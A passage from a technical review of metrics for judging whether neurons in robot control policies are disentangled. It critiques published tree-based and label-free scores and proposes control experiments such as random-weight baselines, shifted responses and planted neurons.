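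The modularity result is less reliable. An appendix to the same paper gives a second set of pendulum modularities, described as using the same tree settings. The NCP's value is again 0.9551, but the GRU's is 0.9550 instead of 0.9096, which moves it from fifth place to nearly tied for first. The variance and MIG values agree between the two sets, so one of the modularity columns probably contains a mistake. The rankings also change under other tree settings.

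The NCP also has the second-lowest average reward, and the spread of its rewards suggests that some runs stopped well short of the target. Wang and colleagues consider the rewards comparable, which is fair for the averages given how much the rewards vary across runs. It would still be useful to see the scores of the successful runs alone.

| HalfCheetah | Variance (lower is better) | Calibrated MIG | Calibrated modularity | Reward |
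|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.0187 (0.002) | 0.182 (0.013) | 0.9622 (0.008) | 5,187 (2,459) |
| GRU | 0.0259 (0.002) | 0.183 (0.022) | 0.9713 (0.009) | 3,857 (1,449) |
| LSTM | 0.0108 (0.002) | 0.145 (0.025) | 0.9600 (0.002) | 4,123 (1,751) |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0210 (0.003) | 0.188 (0.029) | 0.9701 (0.007) | 3,473 (1,735) |
| CfC | 0.0234 (0.004) | 0.160 (0.019) | 0.9628 (0.009) | 5,195 (2,293) |
| NCP | 0.0107 (0.001) | 0.216 (0.042) | 0.9791 (0.005) | 5,823 (513) |

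On HalfCheetah, the NCP ranks first on all three scores, though its variance is nearly the same as the LSTM's and its lead on MIG is only about 1.2 standard errors. The LSTM again combines a low variance with the lowest MIG. Wang and colleagues suggest that its responses are concentrated on each path but don't identify the path uniquely. Neurons that vary little overall would produce the same pattern, and measuring each neuron's total variance would distinguish the two explanations.

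The rewards complicate this comparison too. The NCP's runs all earned similar rewards, but the other architectures have reward spreads of roughly 1,400 to 2,500, so some of their runs probably learned a poor gait. Including those runs in the average mixes differences in architecture with differences in how often training succeeded.

For driving, the last column is the share of the path that the car covered without a crash. There are no spreads.

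| Driving | Variance (lower is better) | Calibrated MIG | Calibrated modularity | Share of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.9704 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.9801 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.9851 | 1.00 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.9766 | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.9677 | 0.99 |
| NCP | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.9770 | 1.00 |

The NCP's MIG is twice that of the next-highest network, the largest lead in any of the three tasks. Without spreads, we can't tell how much of that lead would remain after retraining. The NCP ranks third on modularity, behind the LSTM and the GRU.

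Modularity differences look tiny in all three tables, partly because the formula divides by $K-1$. Multiplying one minus the modularity by $K-1$ undoes this and gives the average penalty per neuron. A neuron gets 0 if it is pure, and 1 if it carries as much corrected information about one other path as about its best one. The published numbers of paths per neuron imply between 31 and 44 driving paths per network, which gives penalties of about 0.49 for the LSTM, 0.60 for the GRU, 0.74 for the NCP, 0.96 for the ODE-RNN, 1.12 for the FC network and 1.39 for the CfC. The order is the same as for modularity, but the ODE-RNN's penalty is 30% larger than the NCP's, even though their modularity scores differ by only 0.0004.

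The division by $K-1$ matters even more when comparing networks of different sizes. The Decision Transformer's modularity on HalfCheetah was 0.981, slightly above that of the best compact network. But its list of up to 1,024 paths could be more than ten times as long as any compact network's, so the two modularities are not comparable. MIG has a similar problem, since a larger network offers more candidates for both the highest and second-highest mutual information.

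In the driving results, the ODE-RNN covered only 42% of the path, and Wang and colleagues say that it failed to learn a good policy within the training limit. Yet it beats the fully connected network, which never crashed, on both MIG and modularity, and it has the third-lowest variance. None of the three formulas includes the reward or the outcome of an action, so a failed policy can score well if its neurons divide the state space neatly. Before comparing architectures, an evaluator should set a minimum level of task performance and exclude policies that fall below it.

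## Scores that need no factors at all

Unlike all the scores so far, label-free scores don't need a list of factors. They usually compare several networks trained in the same way, and researchers have developed most of them for image models.

### What observations alone cannot settle

Any label-free score is mathematically limited in what it can establish. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without assumptions about the model and the data, nobody can tell a disentangled representation from an entangled one using observations alone.

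Suppose a program draws two independent numbers, $u$ and $v$, from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). It then draws a dot with horizontal position $u$ and vertical position $v$. Now define

$$a = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt 2}.$$

These two numbers are also independent and standard normal. A second program could draw $a$ and $b$ first, calculate $u$ and $v$ from them, and then place the dot. Any given picture is equally likely under either program, so no number of pictures is enough to tell which program made them. Yet a network whose units track $u$ and $v$ is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the pictures and thoroughly mixed if the second one did.

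The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent continuous factors. Let $g$ replace each factor by its percentile, let $h$ replace each percentile by the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and let $A$ be a rotation or reflection that mixes every variable with every other. Then

$$f(u) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(u)))\big)$$

turns the original factors into new ones with the same joint distribution, although each new factor depends on all the old ones. There are infinitely many choices of $A$, so there are infinitely many such sets.

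A label-free score for a network is the same whichever set of factors produced the data, so it can't be right for all of them and depends on an assumption about which set is correct. The score can still be useful if that assumption is true of the data at hand. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. They also list interaction and temporal structure among the promising directions. Their theorem concerns passive observation, whereas a robot's actions provide additional information, which is used by the methods that define factors by what actions change. Dependence between factors probably doesn't avoid the problem, since they expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors.

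The theorem rules out statistical independence as a sufficient test, since $a$ and $b$ are just as independent as $u$ and $v$. In variational autoencoders (VAEs), the models that most of this work uses, measured independence can also depend on which values are tested. A VAE's encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each unit. Its decoder reconstructs the image from values drawn at random from those distributions, and a penalty pulls the distributions towards a standard normal one. When Locatello and colleagues strengthened the methods' regularisation, the randomly drawn values generally became less dependent on each other, but the means, which evaluators usually score, became more dependent in all but one method. Other simple label-free quantities, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear pattern of agreement with supervised scores.

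### Rewarding units that other seeds reproduce

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that disentangled networks resemble each other, while each entangled network is entangled in its own way. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), therefore scores a network by how well other networks reproduce its units.

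Theoretical work by Rolinek and colleagues on why VAEs disentangle supports the first half of the assumption. Near any given image, the VAE's training pushes the decoder to give each unit an effect at right angles to the effects of the others, and to separate factors by how much they change the picture. Moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size end up in different units. Networks trained from different random seeds should then differ only in the order of their units and the sign of each unit's response. The second half has weaker support, mainly from experiments in which networks trained on the same task learned different internal representations.

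UDR takes four steps:

1. Train several networks for each hyperparameter setting (such as the strength of the penalty), changing only the seed.
2. Pair each network with others that have the same setting.
3. Feed both networks in a pair the same images in the same order, and calculate the similarity $R(a,b)$ between every unit $a$ of one and every unit $b$ of the other.
4. Take the median of a network's pairwise scores.

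The similarity is the absolute value of either a rank correlation or a weight in a sparse regression that predicts one network's unit from all of the other's. With $m_a$ for the highest similarity in row $a$ of this table and $m_b$ for the highest in column $b$, the score for a pair of networks is

$$\mathrm{UDR} = \frac{1}{d_1+d_2}\left[\sum_{a}\frac{m_a^2}{\sum_{b}R(a,b)}+\sum_{b}\frac{m_b^2}{\sum_{a}R(a,b)}\right].$$

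The outer sums cover only informative units, $d_1$ in the first network and $d_2$ in the second. A unit is informative if its distribution given an image differs from the standard normal by more than a small threshold. Each term multiplies the strength of a unit's best match by that match's share of the unit's total similarity, so a unit scores 1 only if it has one strong match and no others.

In the dot example, two networks that both track $u$ and $v$ get a UDR of 1, even if their order is reversed or a sign is flipped. If one network tracks $u$ and $v$ and the other tracks $a$ and $b$, all four correlations are 0.71 and the UDR is 0.35. But if both track $a$ and $b$, the UDR is 1 again, because the score measures reproducibility and a mixture that every seed learns is perfectly reproducible.

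Duan and colleagues see an advantage in scoring without labels. One network may represent colour by hue and saturation and another by amounts of red, green and blue, and a supervised score penalises whichever differs from the labels. Similarly, the pendulum unit that tracks energy looks entangled when scored against θ and θ̇, but UDR would reward it if the other seeds also produced an energy unit.

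### How well UDR agrees with supervised scores

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 VAEs, covering six types of model, six settings, 50 seeds and three datasets. Two of the datasets, dSprites and 3D Shapes, have complete labels. 3D Shapes shows an object in a room and varies six factors. On these two datasets, UDR's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four supervised scores. A version that also compares networks with different settings reached 0.60. The supervised scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other.

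If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 means that UDR and a supervised score rank about 69% of pairs of networks in the same order. For two supervised scores, the figure would be about 74%. UDR therefore predicts a supervised score nearly as well as another supervised score does, but any two of these scores would often rank a particular pair of networks differently. The correlations also vary a lot around their averages. For one type of VAE, the correlation between UDR and the mutual information gap was 0.40 on one dataset and 0.81 on the other.

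UDR also had a correlation of 0.56 with a reinforcement learning agent's data efficiency on a simple clustering task. This is encouraging for robotics, but the agent used a separately trained image representation, and UDR did not score the units of the agent's policy.

Duan and colleagues list several limitations:

- UDR can't identify a single disentangled network in a group of entangled ones, because nothing else in the group resembles it.
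- It doesn't penalise missing factors. A network that represents two of five factors cleanly can beat one that represents all five with some mixing.
- It assumes that each factor is a single continuous quantity and that units rise or fall steadily with it.

The last assumption is a problem for joint angles. Suppose one network represents the pendulum's angle by cos θ and sin θ, and another by cos(θ + 45°) and sin(θ + 45°). Both pairs describe the angle equally well, and neither involves any other variable. But if the angles are spread evenly around the circle, every correlation between the two networks is 0.71, and the UDR is 0.35, the same as for the mixed dots. Comparing pairs of units instead of single units would fix this, but the evaluator would need to know which units belong together.

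### Comparing how networks train

Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, compare networks throughout training instead of only at the end. They hypothesise that a design that encourages disentanglement will make the decoder develop similarly from any seed.

Their method records the decoder's hidden activations for a fixed set of images after every epoch, or pass through the training data. Let $T(\tau,i)$ be the list of activations for image $i$ at epoch $\tau$. The similarity of two images at the same epoch is

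$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert T(\tau,i)-T(\tau,j)\rVert^{\alpha}}{\sigma_{\tau,i}^{2}}\right),$$

and the similarity of one image to itself at epochs $\tau$ and $\nu$ is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert T(\tau,i)-T(\nu,i)\rVert^{2}}{\epsilon^{2}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ control how quickly similarity falls with distance, and all other similarities are zero. Holtz and colleagues turn this table into the transition probabilities of a random walk over images and epochs. They stack the tables from all seeds and extract a common set of coordinates, so that each network becomes a cloud of points. Then they measure how far apart two clouds are with the maximum mean discrepancy,

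$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from one cloud, $y$ and $y'$ from the other, and $k$ is another similarity function. The score for a design is the average over pairs of seeds, and a lower value means more similar training.

Because the table compares images instead of units, there is no need to match units between networks. But this weakens the link to disentanglement. If one rotated a VAE's code and undid the rotation in the decoder's first layer, every later activation and the score would stay the same, even though each unit of the code would now be a mixture of the original units. Duan and colleagues reject canonical correlation analysis, another way of comparing networks, for a similar reason. The training-dynamics score can work only if mixed codes also tend to make training less consistent.

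On dSprites, the only image set used for validation, the score's ranking of designs correlated at 0.54 to 0.60 with three supervised scores when each design had five seeds, and at 0.60 to 0.69 with 25. These figures aren't directly comparable with UDR's because they are for averages over seeds, which are less noisy than scores for single networks. The method also doesn't score individual networks. This is a serious gap because Locatello and colleagues found that model type and regularisation strength explained only 59% of the variance in supervised scores, with the rest due to the seed.

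Two other results are hard to interpret. Training was most consistent for codes with four units, which Holtz and colleagues describe as the true number of factors. However, they count the two position coordinates as one factor, and Duan and colleagues count five factors in the same dataset, so four units can't represent each factor separately. Training also generally became less consistent as the penalty grew stronger, which would suggest worse disentanglement, but Duan and colleagues found that a stronger penalty led more networks to score well. Another concern is that training could look very consistent when the decoder has collapsed and gives the same output for every image.

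### Separation between observed features

The Latent Space Separation Index (LSSI), from Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, depends on whether different units are associated with different parts of the input. Its input is a table $A$ with a row for each unit and a column for each of the $p$ input features, such as pixels or the columns of a spreadsheet. There are two ways to fill in the table. One changes a single unit at a time and records how much each feature varies in the decoder's output. The other fits a sparse regression that predicts the units from the features. Lang and colleagues match up the units from several training runs and average the tables before calculating

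$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\sum_{f}\big|\,|A_{kf}|-|A_{jf}|\,\big|}{\sum_{k<j}\sum_{f}\big(|A_{kf}|+|A_{jf}|\big)}.$$

The fraction is 1 if no two units share a feature and 0 if all units have identical rows. The other two terms depend on the $p$ largest entries in the table. The coverage term $c_1$ is the share of features with at least one of these entries. The term $c_2$ is 0 when a single unit holds all of these entries and 1 when they are spread evenly over the informative units.

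Lang and colleagues call the index a "non-causal proxy" for disentanglement, since it describes associations and doesn't show that a unit has recovered a real factor. The caution is justified because factors and features are different things. In a picture of a moving dot, horizontal and vertical position affect the same pixels, so two units that tracked them perfectly, with equal effects on every pixel, would get an LSSI of 0. A network that copied the pendulum's three inputs into three units would get 1, even though two of those inputs describe the same angle.

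Unused units can also inflate the score. If two units are duplicates, their LSSI is 0. Adding eight units with almost no association to any feature raises the score to about 0.89, because each comparison between one of the duplicates and an unused unit counts as perfect separation. The effect is visible in the published results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The new VAE that Lang and colleagues propose scores 0.184, almost double the next-best model's 0.095. When they count only informative units, the two models score 0.096 and 0.072.

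Lang and colleagues validated the index on two synthetic tabular datasets with known factors, and report that it rises consistently with two supervised scores. Their figures don't fully support this. On the smaller dataset, with the regression-based table, one VAE has an LSSI of 0.962 and another 0.597, but the supervised score proposed with the β-VAE model ranks them in the opposite order, at 0.84 and 0.96. Across all six models, the rank correlation between that score and LSSI is 0.37 with the regression table and 0.66 with the decoder table. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the relationship is clearly not monotonic. On the larger dataset, five of the six models score 0.99 or more on both supervised measures, so these measures barely distinguish those five.

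The choice of table can also change a model's ranking. On white wine data, one VAE ranked last of six with the decoder table (0.090) and second with the regression table (0.719). An evaluator who uses LSSI should report the scores from both tables.

### Information scores and skill variables

In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) describe representations by their informativeness, separability and interpretability, all expressed in terms of information. Only interpretability requires a concept for a unit to match. A simple version of the other two uses $I(x;z_i)$, the information unit $i$ carries about the input $x$, and $I(x;z_i\mid z_{-i})$, the information it adds once all the other units are known.

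These quantities are less useful for a policy without memory. Its binned responses depend only on the observation, so $I(x;z_i)$ equals the entropy of the response. A unit that responds to irrelevant detail in a camera image could score higher than one that tracks the lane. VAEs avoid the problem because they sample their latents randomly, which limits how much information each unit can carry.

Unsupervised skill discovery seems a more natural application. A robot practises without a task reward, and its policy receives an extra input, the skill variable, which stays fixed throughout a rollout. Training rewards the policy when a classifier can identify the skill from the robot's behaviour. Nobody labels the skills, but the evaluator sets the skill variable and so knows its value.

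Suppose the variable has two random bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the robot is a motorised rod that can spin in either direction, fast or slowly. With $s$ for the resulting motion, three possible outcomes of training are:

| What the bits do | $I(s;b_2)$ | $I(s;b_2\mid b_1)$ | Does $b_2$ always have the same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ sets the direction, $b_2$ sets the speed | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes |
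| $b_1$ sets the direction, and the rod spins fast if the bits differ | 1 bit | 1 bit | no |
| The rod spins clockwise if the bits match, always at the same speed | 0 bits | 1 bit | no |

The information scores detect the problem in the third row, where $b_2$ gives no information about the motion unless $b_1$ is known. They don't distinguish the first two rows, because the motion reveals both bits in either case. Yet in the second row, $b_2 = 1$ means "fast" in one direction and "slow" in the other. The impossibility theorem applies here too, because exchanging the behaviours assigned to two skill codes changes what the bits mean without changing the probabilities that the scores use.

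Measuring information about speed alone would distinguish the two cases, since $b_2$ carries 1 bit about speed in the first row and none in the second. But the evaluator would then be choosing speed as the movement attribute to measure, so the score would no longer be label-free.

### What must change for a robot policy

The argument that disentangled networks resemble each other depends on how VAEs are trained. Ordinary policy training has no decoder and no penalty that pulls each unit towards a standard distribution. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and using sparse wiring, as in neural circuit policies, both make individual neurons special to some degree, but neither guarantees one factor per neuron. A high UDR for a policy is evidence that training reproduces the same neurons, but it does not by itself show that they are disentangled.

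Parts of each method also need replacements. UDR's test for informative units relies on the VAE's distributions. A policy evaluator could instead hold a neuron at its average response and check whether the action changes. The training-dynamics method could use the policy's own hidden activations if someone saved copies of the network during training. Copies from different seeds would be harder to line up, because a reinforcement learning policy generates its own training data, so two seeds may have learned from very different states by the same step. The evaluator could match copies by reward instead of by step.

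LSSI is the hardest to adapt. The nearest equivalent of the decoder's output is the action, but the pendulum has only one action component. With a single column, the only entry above the threshold belongs to one neuron, so $c_2$ is 0 and the index is 0 for every policy. An evaluator could fit the regression table to logged state variables without a decoder, but the index would then be another score based on pseudo-factors.

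Comparing networks trained from different seeds requires giving them the same inputs. The VAEs in UDR all receive the same images, but each policy visits its own states, so step 50 of one rollout does not correspond to step 50 of another. The evaluator can pool an equal number of observations from each policy and feed the whole pool to every network. Some of those observations will be unfamiliar to a given policy, and training did not determine how its neurons respond to them. Reporting a second score for only the observations that resemble states visited by both policies being compared would show how much this matters. Recurrent networks need whole sequences because their responses depend on history, but a sequence recorded from another policy reflects that policy's actions and may be one the network would never have produced.

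Policies can also earn the same reward with different behaviour. One pendulum policy might always start its swing clockwise and another anticlockwise. Each could have a neuron that cleanly marks the first push, but the two neurons would respond in opposite halves of the state space and match poorly. If the policies differ by a known symmetry, as here, the evaluator can mirror one policy's inputs before comparing. Otherwise, they can group policies by behaviour and compare only within groups.

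Grouping requires more seeds than robotics papers usually use. For β-VAEs on dSprites, UDR's correlation with a supervised score was 0.51 with five comparisons per network and 0.61 with 45. Wang and colleagues trained five pendulum policies per architecture, so each policy can be compared with only four others. If four of the five swung clockwise first, the fifth would have no other policy in its group to be compared with.

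## Checking that a score reflects the policy and not the procedure

Decision paths remove the need for labels, but the evaluator derives them from the same neurons they are used to score. Each neuron's tree puts its thresholds where that neuron's average response changes most, so the neuron is bound to carry information about its own paths. The calibrated gaps that Wang and colleagues published still range from 0.14 to 0.39, so differences between the networks also affect the scores. But a score is evidence of learning only if it is higher than the score of a network that has learned nothing.

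### What random weights can score

Let $x$ be the pendulum's angle and $y$ its velocity, both rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that they are independent and evenly spread. An untrained network has two neurons, and its random starting weights happen to make them respond to

$$z_1 = x + \tfrac{1}{2}y, \qquad z_2 = y + \tfrac{1}{2}x.$$

Both neurons mix the two variables. If each tree can make only one split, the first tree divides the states at $x = 0$ and the second at $y = 0$. The pooled list then has four paths: $x$ negative, $x$ positive, $y$ negative and $y$ positive.

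Neuron 1 carries 0.64 bits about the sign of $x$ and neuron 2 carries 0.18, while the reverse holds for $y$. With the lower bound that Wang and colleagues used, the formulas give a calibrated MIG of 0.46 and a calibrated modularity of 0.95. The neural circuit policy (NCP), which had the highest averages on the pendulum, scored 0.37 and 0.96. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the published trees had more splits and a real policy doesn't visit all states equally often. Still, the example shows that an untrained network can reach scores of this size. The exact correction would lower the example's scores to 0.28 and 0.79.

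The random weights could also have made both neurons depend mainly on $x$, as in $x + y/2$ and $x - y/2$. Both trees would then split on $x$, and the calibrated scores would rise to 0.64 and 1. The calibrated MIG ignores the duplication, and the list would no longer contain a path about $y$ that could show that the neurons mix $x$ and $y$.

### Two networks, two lists of factors

Each network supplies its own factors, so comparing two networks also means comparing two lists of factors. In the earlier network A, one neuron gives the sign of the angle and the other gives the sign of the velocity, while in network B both neurons give the sign of the angle. Each network gets a calibrated MIG of 1 on its own list. On A's list, B's score falls to 0.5 because neither of its neurons is informative about the two velocity paths, which makes the gaps for those paths 0.

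Pooling the lists makes the comparison fairer, but only if the evaluator removes duplicates. A and B together supply eight paths, six of them about the angle, and B would score 0.75 on that pool. With one copy of each path, it would score 0.5 again. Real paths are rarely identical, so the evaluator needs a rule for merging them, such as treating two paths as one if they agree on 95% of time steps. Drawing the same number of paths from every network also prevents networks with more complicated trees from dominating the pool.

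If a pool draws equally on 30 policies, such as six architectures with five seeds each, a policy's own paths make up about a thirtieth of it, so little circularity remains. Scoring each policy only on the other 29 policies' paths removes the circularity completely, but each policy is then scored on a slightly different list.

A low score on other policies' factors can also mean that the policies behave differently, so here too the evaluator should compare policies that behave alike. If a path is almost never on in one policy's rollouts, the evaluator should also drop it for every policy.

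### The control protocol

| Control | Procedure | Result that counts against the score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out rollouts | Fit the trees on half of the rollouts and compute the scores on the other half | The scores are clearly worse on the second half | Almost no computation, but less data for each step |
| Other settings | Change the bins, tree depth, leaf size and state variables | The networks change places | New trees for each setting; new rollouts if the logs lack a variable |
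| Shifted responses | Shift each neuron's responses in time, refit the trees and rescore, at least 200 times | The real score is within the range of the shifted ones | Hundreds of sets of small trees |
| Random rules | Replace the fitted thresholds with random ones that give leaves of similar size | The random rules score about as well as the fitted ones | The same as for shifted responses |
| Untrained networks | Feed the trained policy's observations to networks of the same shape with random weights, then fit trees and score | The untrained networks score about as well as the trained one | One pass over the recorded observations per network |
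| Shared factors | Score every network on a common pool, or on other networks' paths | A network's lead disappears | No training, but many more scores to compute |
| Planted neurons | Replace the responses with artificial ones whose selectivity the evaluator has chosen | Pure and mixed neurons get similar scores | Mostly programming time |
| Repeated seeds | Train each architecture again from new seeds | Architectures differ no more than seeds do | Full training for every seed |

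Only the last control requires more training. Most of the others need just one trained policy and its logs, but the one that involves shared factors needs at least one more policy.

Wang and colleagues compute the variance on the same rollouts they use to fit the decision trees. The trees minimise nearly the same quantity, so the published variances are somewhat too low. The bias looks negligible for the pendulum, where each leaf has at least 1,000 time steps. But if the rollouts contain only as much information as 100 independent steps, a split chosen in advance explains about 1% of an unrelated neuron's variance by chance, and the best of many possible splits explains several times as much. Some of these chance splits can survive the default pruning. The evaluator should compute the variance on whole rollouts held out from training, because time steps held out at random would have near-copies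 in the training half.

**Shifted responses.** Shifting a neuron's responses in time keeps their slow rhythm but breaks their link to the state. Ordinary significance tests treat time steps as independent, so they often detect links that aren't real when responses change slowly. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) measured this error for a tool that finds which neurons in a mouse's brain respond to which behaviours. In simulations where 5% of the neuron–behaviour pairs had a real link, only 6–13% of the pairs that ordinary tests detected were real.

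The evaluator has to repeat, on the shifted copies, every choice made on the real data. INTENSE searches for the delay, up to two seconds either way, at which a neuron and a behaviour share the most information, but it doesn't repeat the search for the shifted copies. Pospelov and colleagues tested this on data with no real link between neurons and behaviour. A cutoff meant to let through 1 pair in 1,000 let through 3.4 to 6.4 per 1,000 with the delay search and 0.8 to 1.8 without it. They brought the rate down to 0.6 per 1,000 or less by also requiring 0.04 bits more information than chance. The delay search chose among at most 25 candidates, while a tree chooses among thousands of thresholds, so keeping the original trees for the shifted responses would probably cause a larger error than INTENSE had.

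Pairing a neuron's responses with the states from a different rollout at the same step is a stricter alternative to shifting, because it preserves whatever all rollouts share. For example, pendulum rollouts that start with the rod hanging down and end with it upright share a time course. A recurrent neuron that only tracked the time since the start would keep much of its score under this pairing but lose it under shifting.

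A policy that scores higher than its shifted copies did not get its score by chance, but this test is easy to pass. The untrained neurons $z_1$ and $z_2$ would pass it too, because they depend on the state. Only the comparison with untrained networks shows whether training made a difference.

### Random baselines in language models

Researchers who study language models have run this comparison on a large scale. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers hope it corresponds to one concept. A language model scores a latent by writing a description of when it is active, then using that description to judge whether the marked words in some text activate it.

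In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this score to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores. A control given fresh noise in place of each word scored close to chance, so the score can detect a complete lack of structure.

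Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a structure of rare, separate features, which random layers preserve or even strengthen. Random layers could also preserve structure in robot data. A runner's joint angles repeat with every stride, so the output of a neuron with random weights would also rise and fall with the stride, and its tree would contain rules that look like phases of the gait. The untrained network should therefore receive the trained policy's observations. If it controlled the robot itself, its observations would contain no gait, and the baseline would be misleadingly weak.

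The choice of random weights also matters. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random weights scaled to match the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did. In a policy with tanh neurons, small weights make the responses nearly linear, while large weights make a neuron act almost like a switch, which a decision tree can fit more easily. An evaluator should therefore test the policy with its starting weights and again with its trained weights shuffled within each layer.

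Random networks don't always match trained ones. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between the two in the smaller language models, and they cite earlier studies in which trained models clearly did better, one on single-layer transformers and another on chess models. They could also separate trained from random models by measuring the variety of words each latent responded to. In later layers, latents in the trained models responded to a wider variety, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few words. We therefore can't predict from the language-model results how a robot policy would compare with its own random baseline.

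In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model it explains. They trained autoencoders in which some parts kept their random starting values or had to stay close to them. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single latents match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's knowledge.

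These results are striking, but one of the versions is less random than the label suggests. Its directions could change during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction can meet that condition and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its start, which leaves considerable room for learning. The reconstruction result, 0.79 of the variance against 0.85, appears to come from this version. The versions with completely frozen parts are a stricter test.

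For tree-based scores, the equivalent control uses random rules. In the untrained example above, almost any threshold on $x$ near the middle of its range would give a similar MIG, so a good score wouldn't show that the fitted thresholds mark real boundaries in the network's behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known factors. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and checked how many directions each type recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%. Explained variance was therefore almost no guide to whether an autoencoder had found the right factors. The variance score for decision paths also measures fit, so it needs the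 same kind of check.

### Neurons with planted selectivity

INTENSE provides a detailed example to follow for such a check. Pospelov and colleagues took one recorded session from each of 16 mice and kept the behaviour, with all its correlations, unchanged. They replaced the real neurons with artificial ones that responded to a place, to one object or to nothing. Each category had 640 neurons, and the selective ones fired 4, 8, 16 or 32 times as often in their preferred state as at baseline. The team then ran the full analysis, whose last step determines whether a neuron's second label is real or only reflects correlated behaviours. This step applies fixed rules to overlapping labels and, for other pairs, uses the conditional mutual information that the calibrated scores approximate.

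| Planted selectivity | Neurons | True label detected | Kept it alone | Kept it with extra labels | Ended with another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place inside a marked zone | 640 | 400 | 370 | 30 | 0 |
| A place outside the zones | 640 | 342 | 301 | 41 | 0 |
| An object | 640 | 338 | 335 | 0 | 3 |
| Nothing | 640 | none to detect | – | – | 0 |

Pospelov and colleagues conclude that the last step loses almost no true selectivity, which is right for the neurons that reached it. Of those 1,080 neurons, 3 ended with the wrong label and 71 had an extra one. But the analysis as a whole missed 840 of the 1,920 selective neurons, or 44%, so the last step's error rate alone makes the tool look better than it is. Some of these misses were unavoidable because the weakest neurons barely responded. Extra labels were most common for places outside the zones, at 12% of the detected neurons. None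 of the 640 unselective neurons received a label, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%.

The same approach can show how much mixing an analysis produces by itself. After the last step, 11.2% of the selective neurons in the real recordings still had two or more labels. Pospelov and colleagues used artificial neurons to estimate what that share would be if every real neuron followed only one variable, and got 4.5%. They accounted for how much information each neuron carried, because in most categories the more informative artificial neurons received extra labels more often. The difference between the two shares, rather than the 11.2% alone, is good evidence that some of the real neurons are mixed.

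A robotics evaluator can do the same with the pendulum. They would keep the states and actions from the recorded rollouts, replace the neuron responses, and build several artificial networks:

- a pure network, with each neuron following a separate rule about the state;
- a duplicated network, with two neurons for every rule;
- a mixed network, whose neurons add the responses of two rules;
- a network with one neuron that follows the rod's energy;
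- an unrelated network, with responses from other rollouts.

The tree-based scores should put the pure network above the mixed and unrelated ones. We shouldn't expect the calibrated MIG to penalise the duplicated network, and whether the energy neuron looks pure depends on which variables the trees receive. Repeating the test with many random choices of rules gives an error rate, such as how often a mixed network outscores a pure one. The pure networks also provide a realistic maximum. If they average a MIG of only 0.5 on these rollouts, a trained policy's 0.37 looks much better than against the theoretical maximum of 1.

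Some parts of the mouse experiment don't carry over to policies. Brain recordings contain random firing and a slow optical signal, while a neuron in a policy without memory is an exact function of the observation. In a policy, the apparent noise is whatever the trees can't explain from the logged state, and it usually changes slowly. One way to imitate it is to take the unexplained part of a real policy neuron's response, shift it in time and add it to the planted response. The planted neurons then have about as much noise as the real ones, and it varies over time in the same way. Matching the noise matters because noise can inflate the modularity computed with the lower bound.

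A planted test can also be too easy for the method. If all the planted neurons follow threshold rules, trees will recover them easily because trees consist of threshold rules. The energy neuron is there to make the test harder. Pospelov and colleagues had a similar concern about another of their benchmarks, since the artificial neurons and the tool came from the same software library. They therefore also tested the tool on recordings from another laboratory, where it found 77% of the cells that the laboratory had labelled as sensitive to head direction, compared with 29% for a standard regression method.

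### The published robustness tables

Wang and colleagues tested one of the controls by recomputing their pendulum scores with different tree settings. They varied the pruning value and the minimum leaf size one at a time, which gives five distinct settings, with five seeds per architecture. The table below lists the best network for each score, with the runner-up in brackets.

| Tree setting | Lowest variance | Highest calibrated MIG | Highest calibrated modularity |
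|---|---|---|---|
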